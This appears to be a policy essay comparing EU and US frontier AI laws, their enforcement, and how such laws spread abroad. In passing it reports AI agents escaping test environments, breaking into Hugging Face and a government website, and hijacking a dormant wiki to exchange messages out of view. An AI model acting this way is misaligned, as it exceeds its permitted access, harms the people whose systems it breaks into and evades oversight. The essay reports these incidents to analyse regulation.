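In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 doesn't mention external experts, and CSIS reads it as allowing a company to do the evaluation itself. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore dispute her reading. A country that copied Article 55 without the Code would not clearly require outside evaluation.

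### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then, its access to new models depended on developers' willingness to grant it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered to let officials examine its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, and that the Commission welcomed the offer but could not have demanded access.

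The European Commission can now demand information and evaluate a model itself. The law firm Sorainen (2026) notes that a regulation of 20 July sets out the procedure, including access through the interfaces that software uses to query a model. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

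The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. It must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

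The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

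By then the office also had real incidents to deal with. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its own models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

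The reporting duty has worked only in part. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website in the spring to exchange messages. OpenAI reported this to the Commission, but Regnier would not say when, so outsiders can't judge whether it did so without undue delay. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

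The Act may not even cover an escape during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that some experts consider the Act inapplicable to tests before a model's market launch. A Commission official replied that it can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The text offers support for both views. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from development. SB 53 largely avoids this dispute because it covers a developer from the start of training and explicitly addresses internal use, so its wording is the better one to copy on this point.

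Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had found no breach, and in November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step. Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Its enforcement unit had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 more people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 joined the enforcement unit, it would have fewer than half that number.

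### Where the European and American rules differ

CSIS concludes that the nine frameworks it compared disagree on what to govern but agree on how to govern a frontier model. All nine include the same four duties, from writing a safety framework to reducing risks. CSIS doesn't think the Americans got these duties from the EU, as the "Brussels effect" (the spread of EU rules abroad) would suggest. It points out that the same people and companies worked on several of the texts. For example, Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and was vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter.

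The EU's rules cover more risks than the American laws. Both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the EU adds large-scale harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The EU also has no equivalent of the American minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

That changes which incidents a company must report. In the EU, serious incidents include the death of one person, a serious cybersecurity breach, and serious harm to property or the environment. The first category of California's definition leaves out a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, but under the Code such a theft would most naturally count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

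The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harm. New York allows 72 hours for a critical safety incident, so it is stricter about deaths and slightly more lenient about infrastructure. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the SB 53 and EU reporting systems that found other gaps, such as the lack of any duty to report near misses or any way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

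The EU is not stricter on every point. Experts told CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, too burdensome. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit by statute, while the EU requires outside evaluation only through a voluntary code. An Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance, whereas an evaluator under the EU code tests what the model can do, so a company could pass either check and fail the other.

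### How many models each law covers

Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It counted about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By those counts, the EU's systemic-risk duties would cover about eighteen models, and the American laws would cover three.

The direction of that difference is certain because the EU threshold is lower, but the numbers are rough. Epoch AI's own list from mid-2025 already had 33 models above 10^25, nearly twice CSIS's total a year later. A model's training compute doesn't shrink afterwards, so Epoch AI and CSIS must have selected models differently. Many developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate training compute, so outsiders have to infer them from hardware, cost or performance. A new model may be missing because nobody has estimated its compute. CSIS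 infers from its count that SB 53 in practice covers only xAI and OpenAI, while Brookings estimated five to eight companies.

Regulators have better access to the facts but cannot check them independently. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU relies on compute figures that developers report themselves. The Commission can designate a model whose developer failed to notify it, but must first find out about the model.

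The European threshold may also change. The Commission says it is reviewing the figure, which it can amend without a new act of parliament. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. That would cut the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk from about eighteen to three, by CSIS's count. A country that copies 10^25 today should therefore give its regulator a way to update the number.

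### Two companies under both laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $200 million trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a company with annual revenue of $20 billion trains one with 2 × 10^26. Both offer their models in the EU and in California.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Annual revenue | $200 million | $20 billion |
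| EU category | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
| EU duties | Notification, Article 53 and Article 55 | The same |
| Largest EU fine | €15 million | $600 million |
| Category under SB 53 | Not a frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Duties under SB 53 | None | All, including a safety framework and incident reports |
| Largest penalty under SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation |

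For the smaller company, 3% of revenue is $6 million, so the €15 million maximum applies. As long as a euro is worth more than a dollar, that is at least 7.5% of its revenue, a larger share than the maximum for the larger company. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine, so the actual fine might be well below the limit. If the same company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require it to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but California could not seek a civil penalty because the company's revenue is below $500 million.

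For the larger company, with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations at its maximum penalty of $1 million, or 0.005% of the company's revenue, to reach that sum. New York would have to prove about 200, because it allows $3 million for each violation after the first. No developer has yet paid a fine under the EU's chapter, so these figures compare what the laws allow, not what regulators do.

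### What the delay of the high-risk rules suggests

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This delayed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change.

The high-risk rules needed more preparation than the model chapter. Lawfare explains that the proposal tied their start to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check whether products comply. Those standards have to work for many kinds of product and employer, and all 27 countries need a competent authority. The model chapter needed one central regulator and one code of practice for a few dozen companies. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Omnibus also centralises oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models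 in that regulator, the AI Office, to reduce fragmentation.

This is a reason for a country with a small civil service to start with the frontier chapter, but not to stop there. The EU's rules on banned uses and on labelling AI content were not delayed in the same way, so a legislature could adopt those along with the frontier chapter and leave the high-risk rules for later. A frontier chapter alone would also miss many harms from the same companies' products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts that when manipulated sexual images made with xAI's Grok spread on X in January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A country without a similar platform law would have had to rely on its other statutes.

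The chapter is also hard to copy on its own. Its duties are brief because the Code supplies the detail, and companies take the threat of a recall seriously because they want to sell in the EU. A smaller country could avoid much of the drafting by accepting compliance with the Code and requiring developers to send it the same documents. It would still need staff who could read those documents critically and a way to make foreign companies respond.

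Schwab and colleagues also cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who is more sceptical of the Act as a model for other countries. He argues that repeated delays have made it falter and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The criticism about delays is fair for the high-risk rules but not for the model chapter, which the Commission began enforcing on schedule. The criticism about enforcement will be hard to judge until the Commission either penalises a large American developer or finds a serious breach and backs down.

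## By what routes could a frontier law spread from one country to another?

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice changes the choices of others. Similar laws alone don't prove diffusion, since two countries may react separately to the same event. To say that a frontier law has spread, one needs some idea of how it influenced other governments and what evidence that influence would leave.

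### Learning, competition, emulation and coercion

*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) sorts explanations for the worldwide spread of free-market and democratic reforms into four mechanisms: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) found all four in the spread of smoking restrictions among 675 American cities. Larger cities were better at learning from earlier adopters and less likely simply to imitate them. A small country without AI specialists may, like the smaller cities, be worse at learning from earlier adopters and more likely to imitate them.

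A government learns from other countries when it changes its view of a policy after seeing how it worked there. If governments were learning from frontier laws this way, ministers would cite results, such as the number of incidents reported or a danger that an audit uncovered, and would keep the clauses that worked and drop those that failed. Few such results exist yet, because the first official incident summaries and audits are still to come. Until then, governments can learn from how others drafted their laws, but little from what those laws achieved. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) finds useful lessons in the European code even for countries that are moving away from hard regulation. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* adds that in a field moving this fast, other countries will take a law as a model only if it is good.

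Competition spreads rules when a government fears losing companies or investment to a place with different ones. The main evidence would be a government loosening or delaying its rules soon after a rival does, and giving the rival as its reason. *The Washington Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes European leaders who called for a pause in the AI Act because they feared that a lightly regulated United States would leave Europe behind. A country with no frontier developer has less to lose from adopting a frontier law. It may want data centres, but the American state laws put no duties on data centre operators, so copying one of these laws would give data centre investors little reason to go elsewhere.

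Emulation means passing a law because a respected peer has one, or because modern states are expected to have one, regardless of its effects. The best sign is a copied clause that does nothing in its new setting. New York's legislators kept California's finding about wildfire forecasting, which is harmless. A whistleblower clause for laboratory staff in a country where no frontier developer employs anyone would be stronger evidence.

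Another sign of emulation is a law that seems adequate as written but has little force. According to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Peru has two AI laws that echo the European blueprint, but analysts doubt that its authorities can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern across twenty jurisdictions. Sixteen address at least three of the four areas studied, which range from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. This pattern is consistent with emulation but doesn't prove it, because a government worried about investment would also choose soft rules.

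Coercion covers threats and conditional rewards from a stronger government or an international body. Signs of it would include a demand, a consequence for refusing, and a policy that changes back once the pressure ends. Most of the visible pressure on AI policy has been against regulation. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* recounts how the American commerce secretary linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. No major power is known to have made trade or aid conditional on passing a frontier law.

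### The Brussels effect and the California effect

A law can also spread through the companies it regulates. The legal scholar Anu Bradford proposed the theory of the Brussels effect to explain why businesses often comply with EU requirements, according to Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*. A company that must meet a strict European standard anyway may find it cheaper to offer one product worldwide than to make two versions, so the EU need not persuade or threaten anyone abroad. This is called the de facto effect, and the de jure effect follows when other governments write similar rules into their own law. EU lawmakers cited the prospect of a Brussels effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

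Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the Act while it was still a proposal. They identified four reasons why a government might copy EU rules:

- it expects them to be of high quality and to suit its own goals
- the EU promotes them in international institutions and negotiations
- companies already follow them, so the local law adds little burden
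- the EU rewards countries that adopt them, for instance through trade rules

The first overlaps with learning and emulation, and the last is a mild form of coercion. The third connects the de facto effect to the de jure one. If developers already apply European safety measures everywhere, a government elsewhere can pass a similar law with little difficulty, but it can also decide that it doesn't need one.

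Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely and distinguishes four versions of it. The first is laws that apply outside the EU by their own terms. A San Francisco developer that follows the AI Act for its European customers is obeying a law that covers it. It exports the rule only if it gives Australian customers the same protection.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. The article takes this as a sign of the Act's global reach, but a citation doesn't show what a company does for customers outside Europe. An American company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act there and may well mention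 it to investors.

David Vogel's California effect is older and puts more weight on politics. His main example in *Trading Up* (1995) was California's strict car emission standards. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell in that large, rich market, and other states later adopted the standards. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule gain if their competitors must meet it too, so some lobby for it.

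At least one frontier AI company, Anthropic, is in that position. It already publishes a safety framework, and CSIS notes that it offered legislators proposed transparency rules that could be "applied at the federal, state, or international level". Siegmann and Anderljung also raised the possibility that Californian AI rules would influence federal ones. This has begun to happen, at least in draft, as CSIS finds the core duties of the state laws in the federal Obernolte-Trahan draft bill.

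### Testing the conditions on a frontier law

Network Law Review lists five conditions for the Brussels effect. The market must be worth entering, the regulator must be capable, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The target must be inelastic, meaning regulation doesn't drive it away. It must also be hard to offer one version of the product in the regulated market and another elsewhere.

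The EU, with 450 million consumers (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*), easily has a large enough market to set a worldwide standard. California also has a large market, with the added advantage that several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. Few other places could set a worldwide standard through market size. In a country of Australia's size, a company is more likely to apply its existing global practice than to change that practice to fit local law.

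**Regulatory capacity** is less certain, because the AI Office has few enforcement staff. SB 53 takes less expertise to run because companies write their own frameworks, but then the commitments that spread are the ones companies chose to make.

Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a law can have an effect abroad only if it is stricter than other countries' laws in at least one respect. SB 53 mostly made existing company practices a legal duty, so it added few new practices that could spread to other countries. It is more likely to influence them through governments that copy its text. No frontier law is the strictest on every point, so a company that wanted one routine worldwide would have to combine requirements from several laws, and the result would match no country's statute.

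A frontier law is better placed to spread if its targets cannot move. Bradford contrasted consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can leave, and a frontier law can be tied to either. If it applies to anyone who offers a model to local residents, a developer can't escape it by moving its laboratory. If it applies only to companies that train models within the territory, a developer can do its next training run somewhere else. The EU's chapter and New York's act both cover models built elsewhere, so on this condition they are better starting points than a law that covers only local training.

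Customers also have some freedom to move, since they can run a model with published weights without dealing further with its developer. The cost of compliance alone probably won't drive them to do that, because it is small compared with the cost of training, but late releases or missing features might.

Whether a developer can split its product by market is the most disputed condition, and the history of data protection has shaped the dispute.

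### What spread after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It is the standard example of the Brussels effect, but it spread by several routes at once.

Companies extended some of the GDPR voluntarily. Mok (2025), in *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, notes that many multinationals applied their European compliance elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, offered the main GDPR rights to its consumers everywhere. Facebook instead moved its contracts with about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one that spring, which took them out of the GDPR's reach. Even in the textbook case, a company could split its obligations by country when it wanted to.

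Governments also passed similar laws, and the EU gave them a commercial reason to stay close to the original. The Commission can issue an "adequacy" decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to a country whose protection it judges sufficient. Japan received one in 2019 after agreeing to extra safeguards for European data. Such a decision is the conditional reward on Siegmann and Anderljung's list.

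Some countries copied the European law more closely than others. Brazil's 2018 law closely follows its structure. China's 2021 law gives people many of the same rights against companies, but leaves the state much more freedom to use their data. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to copy AI rules selectively too. They thought it was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-inspired regulation, but unlikely to protect individuals from the state's own use of AI.

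So far, governments have copied the AI Act much less than the GDPR. Besides Peru, *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, gives two reasons: the Act depends on institutions that only the EU has, and its details reflect political compromises within the EU. Both apply to the frontier chapter, which relies on the AI Office and the Code of Practice and includes copyright provisions that settle a European dispute. The Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so a country that passes its own frontier chapter gains no easier access to the European market.

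The comparison is a little unfair because the AI Act has had less time to spread. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that already had an adequacy rule, so other countries had two decades to get used to European privacy law. Enforcement of the AI Act's frontier chapter has barely begun. The small number of copies counts against Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction of de jure diffusion, but it is too early to call it wrong.

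### Can a developer split its compliance by country?

Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, argued in an April 2026 essay that AI compliance is easier to divide by country than data protection was. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, after which keeping a weaker system for other countries made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, giving European regulators the full risk assessment and other countries the minimum their laws require. Maintaining these two tiers costs little because the developer has already built the model, which is the expensive part.

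Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Safety requirements may eventually force developers to change the model itself. European rules could then shape practice everywhere, if regulators specify them early enough. While guidance remains vague, companies build a separate compliance package for each jurisdiction, and these are costly to unify later.

M. V. Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, treats that exception as the general case. According to Schwab and colleagues, she argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice all apply to the model rather than to particular products built with it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

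A frontier law contains several kinds of duty that don't all divide in the same way, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to one country? | What reaches a country without a frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Hardly | The protection itself |
| Evaluation before release | The test, no; the report, yes | A better-tested model, but not the results |
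| Safeguards trained into the model | Only by maintaining a second model | The same safeguards |
| Filters and access limits around the model | Yes | Whatever the company decides |
| Published safety framework | The text, no; its legal force, yes | A document with no local authority behind it |
| Incident notice | Yes | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |

Weight security best supports Iradukunda's argument. A thief who steals one copy has the whole model, so protecting only the copies in European data centres would achieve very little. Evaluation is partly similar. Once a developer has tested whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, the result holds in every country where people can use that model, but the developer can choose to send it only to Brussels.

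Safeguards are harder to classify, because only some are built into the model. A company may train a model early in its development to refuse dangerous requests, and every customer then gets the same behaviour. Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a model this early "early forking" and expect companies to avoid it, because they would have to maintain two versions. Many other safeguards are separate from the model and easy to vary, such as filters that screen requests or rules about who may have an account. CSIS reports that in June 2026 an American export control directive blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Complying with the directive requires a company to treat users of the same model differently according to nationality, and a company that can do this for export control can also do it for safety. Iradukunda's argument is therefore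 too strong if it covers every measure a developer takes to reduce risk.

Incident reporting is the clearest case for Christoph, since a company can report to one agency and no other. The developer will usually fix the model for all its customers, so the repair may well reach everyone, but a government whose hospital or ministry was the target needs to know before then.

The most expensive duties for a developer, such as securing weights and testing models, are largely the ones that already benefit other countries. A country that passed its own law would mainly gain a right to enforce and access to incident reports, unredacted frameworks and test results, which cost the developer little to share once it has produced them for someone else. The country would still depend on the foreign law to keep the expensive work going, and would be exposed if that law disappeared.

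In his February essay, Christoph proposes that every evaluation report include a standard summary of which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evidence met its own standard without ordering a second test. He expects that if the AI Office accepts reports in any form, each country will design its own template, and a developer might have to prepare five packages.

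He limits the argument mainly to countries that import AI. A government that wants its own AI industry may prefer a separate system, even if it costs more, because it builds up local evaluators.

### Did the frameworks spread or grow up together?

The texts of the frontier frameworks may have evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, whereas all of these accounts assume that a law starts in one place and spreads to others. CSIS observes that the same people and companies worked on several of the frameworks, which supports this alternative.

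On this account, the first influential text was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, from which the state laws took their compute threshold. European negotiators were working on their own frontier chapter at about the same time and used the order as a benchmark, although they settled on a lower threshold. They also drew on a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, published the same month as the order. According to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, members of the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act said that the G7 code directly inspired some sections, including the provision encouraging codes of practice for general-purpose models.

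The EU and US state efforts involved many of the same people and organizations. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 in California and began chairing his working group on the EU's Code shortly after the bill was vetoed. Many of the same campaign groups worked on both the Code and the state bills, in some cases with money from the same philanthropic funders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on nearly every proposal. Company practice was also a source of the rules. CSIS finds that the bills that became law were the modest ones that resembled what developers already did.

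A network of this kind shows how ideas could have travelled, but not in which direction. An expert who worked on the European code and then advised California might have carried European ideas with him, which would be a Brussels effect by another route. CSIS itself allows that EU policy may have had some influence. Still, the sequence of events fits joint development better than export from Brussels. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, reaches the compatible conclusion that the AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which authorities try their own approaches to a shared goal and revise them in light of one another's experience.

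Once a text exists, other legislatures can copy it. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after SB 53 reached its final form, when the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. New York dropped its bill's proposed ban on releasing high-risk models and its category for small models distilled from larger ones. A foreign legislature might also follow a finished text, even where no local developer is lobbying for the milder version.

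Countries outside these networks are in a different position. CSIS notes that the Global South was conspicuously absent. It was also largely absent from the negotiation of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. Eleven non-member states helped to negotiate that treaty, and Schwab and colleagues count five from Latin America, six rich countries and none from Africa. Australia, by contrast, belongs to the international network of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, so its plan to legislate is roughly what one would expect from the co-evolution account.

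A government that was not part of the discussions receives a finished text without the reasons behind it. A drafter who reads only the text of SB 53 won't learn that the legislature considered mandatory audits and dropped them, and could assume that experts advised leaving them out. The text will also reflect other countries' priorities, such as a catastrophe threshold of $1 billion, even though a much smaller disaster could cripple a poor economy.

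A country that was absent from the early discussions can still draft a demanding law. Kenya and Nigeria both have bills that would make developers assess risks, evaluate their models and report incidents, though neither has been enacted. Kenya is also the only African country on Christoph's list of the evaluation network's members. Iradukunda suggests that a country could also take part by keeping its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code, and sharing it with the AI Office, which can demand information and changes from developers. She warns, however, that in such partnerships the side with more resources tends to set the agenda and the methods.

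## What power does a country without a frontier developer have over foreign ones?

A country without a frontier developer can pass a frontier law more easily than California could, because no local company has to pay for compliance and so none has a strong reason to fight the bill. Enforcing the law is harder, because the developer's engineers, training records and unreleased models are all abroad. Schwab and colleagues write that such a country must govern models built by companies it "cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the problem. A government can tax local sales and could require a licence for them, but it has no direct control over the training.

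In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them (Narayan, 2026). Those inspectors could enter the mills, but a country without a frontier developer may not have similar access to foreign ones.

### Market access

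A government's strongest power over a foreign developer is over whether it may sell to the country's residents. The government can forbid the developer to offer models locally until it meets certain conditions, and can enforce the ban at home by ordering app stores, payment companies and internet providers to stop dealing with it. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access within about a month.

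The company can also withhold a product or feature. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. In 2024 it kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Holding back one model costs a company much less than leaving the country, and local customers may blame their own government for the delay.

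A simple inequality shows when a company would rather stay:

P − A > C + R

P is the company's yearly profit from the country, and A is what it could earn by using the same computer chips for customers elsewhere. C is the yearly cost of complying, and R is the cost to the company if other countries follow the precedent and impose similar rules.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in a May 2026 essay that a foreign buyer's market power over frontier AI developers is "strongly diminished", though it hasn't disappeared (Leicht, in *Cut Off*). Another copy of an office program costs its maker almost nothing, so a foreign sale is nearly pure gain. But every answer from a frontier model uses scarce computing power, which a developer that loses a foreign buyer can sell to another customer.

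Suppose a company earns $200 million a year in a country. If it has spare chips, it gives up no sales elsewhere by staying, so the country could impose costs of up to $200 million before the company would do better to leave. If customers elsewhere would pay $180 million for the same computing power, the limit falls to $20 million. In either case, the company would do better to accept a reporting duty that costs $2 million than to leave. It would do better to accept a demand for $100 million of retraining only if it had spare chips. These figures are invented, and a real company would also consider its reputation and future growth.

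A duty that costs a developer little to meet in one country can become a large burden if thirty countries each write their own version. A country can reduce that burden by copying an existing form and deadline. Countries that adopt the same wording also gain bargaining power, because together they are a larger market, and complying in all of them costs little more than complying in one.

Conditions on market access should apply to the company as a whole, as well as to each model it sells, so that they can require notice of incidents involving unreleased models. A rule that covered only models on sale in Australia would have missed the OpenAI prototype that broke into a government website there.

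### Purchasing, local offices and data centres

Without passing a law, a government can put conditions into its contracts with developers, such as notice of incidents within 72 hours or access for its testers. It can enforce them by withholding payment, so it doesn't need a foreign court. The United States uses its purchasing power in a similar way. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a directive of 5 June that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts read it as a response to Anthropic's legal battle with the Pentagon. A developer that is willing to fight the Pentagon over terms can also turn down a smaller customer.

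Some governments go further and favour domestic suppliers. Leicht warns in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that this deprives an economy of the best tools, so its companies fall behind and need protection themselves. A safety condition that any supplier can satisfy avoids this problem, unless all the frontier developers refuse to comply.

Local subsidiaries give a regulator someone to deal with. The EU's AI Act requires a general-purpose model provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. A subsidiary may also have a bank account and staff, but a sales office is unlikely to hold training records, so the law has to require the parent company to supply them and hold the subsidiary responsible if the parent doesn't.

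A 2024 dispute in Brazil shows how a foreign company might respond to enforcement. A Supreme Court judge ordered the social network X to block certain accounts and threatened to arrest its legal representative. X closed its Brazilian office. The judge then had internet providers block the whole service and froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. By early October X had appointed a new representative, paid its fines and complied with the orders, and the service returned. Losing a market of about 20 million users did more to bring X back than the threat of arrest, which had led it to close its office.

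Data centres are harder to move than sales offices. In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes that US allies offer data centres cheap or guaranteed power in return for a contractual promise of access to frontier models. A company that broke this promise would lose power to an expensive data centre. If Washington ordered the company to break it, American investors would have a reason to lobby against the order.

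Leicht wants such a deal to secure access, but a government could also use the contract to ask for notice of incidents. It would have to offer investors terms good enough for them to accept the risk of a power cut. If it instead imposed that risk on every data centre by statute, some investors would build elsewhere. Cutting the power would also be less effective than it looks if the developer could serve local customers from another country.

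### Fines and criminal law

A country can easily collect a fine if the company has money there or customers there owe it money. Otherwise, collection depends largely on whether the company wants to keep doing business in the country. American courts generally do not enforce another country's fines, and California's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes them.

In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €30.5 million against Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. A frontier developer with many European customers would find such a fine harder to ignore, but a developer with few customers in a small country might ignore a fine from that country's regulator.

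If a country gives injured residents a right to sue, they may be able to collect money from a foreign developer even where the country's regulator could not. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award damages to a victim, as long as the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed fair procedures. The developer can contest that jurisdiction, and a victim would still have to prove that the model caused the loss.

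Criminal law can put pressure on individual managers, but the threat is much less credible against an executive in California than against someone who lives in the country or needs to travel there. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. California's SB 53 has only civil penalties, so failing to file a safety report with a foreign regulator would probably not qualify for extradition. Breaking into a computer is a crime in both places, but a prosecutor usually has to prove what a person knew or intended, which is difficult when an AI agent acted without instructions. The threat of prosecution is more useful against deliberate lies to a regulator, though the company can still respond by keeping its senior staff out of the country.

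### A national testing institute

Britain relies mainly on expertise. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In return, developers get a second look at their models from reputable experts. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" gave it access to models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

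A developer can end a voluntary testing arrangement by not sending its next model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants mandatory testing and says that an institute in this position "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain is typical, since Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their survey had the power to act on their own findings.

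An institute can still buy ordinary access to a model after its release without special permission, but by then the public has the model too. Testers also have to use it with its safeguards on, so they learn less about what a thief could do with the weights. The company's terms of use may also prohibit some tests.

Testing also carries risks. Schwab and colleagues cite AISI's record of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A country that sets up an institute therefore needs secure test environments as well as evaluators.

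### Leicht's case against regulating development from abroad

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that most of this effort has the wrong aim. He says countries outside the United States and China cannot constrain the development of frontier models and should govern their deployment instead. By "middle powers" he means advanced economies without a frontier developer of their own.

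He first questions whether Europe could enforce its rules against an American developer. If a rule becomes a real burden, the developer can ask the American government for help and use its own economic influence. European governments fear retaliation, so he expects them to give way. He grants that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool on paper, but doubts that Europe would enforce it the first time it required an American company to give up something important.

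He also thinks the right moment for foreign AI rules has passed. In his view, foreign rules for technology companies work best when mid-level officials negotiate them out of public view and companies build routines around them before politicians take notice. The GDPR may have succeeded this way. AI is now a prominent political issue, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind American companies.

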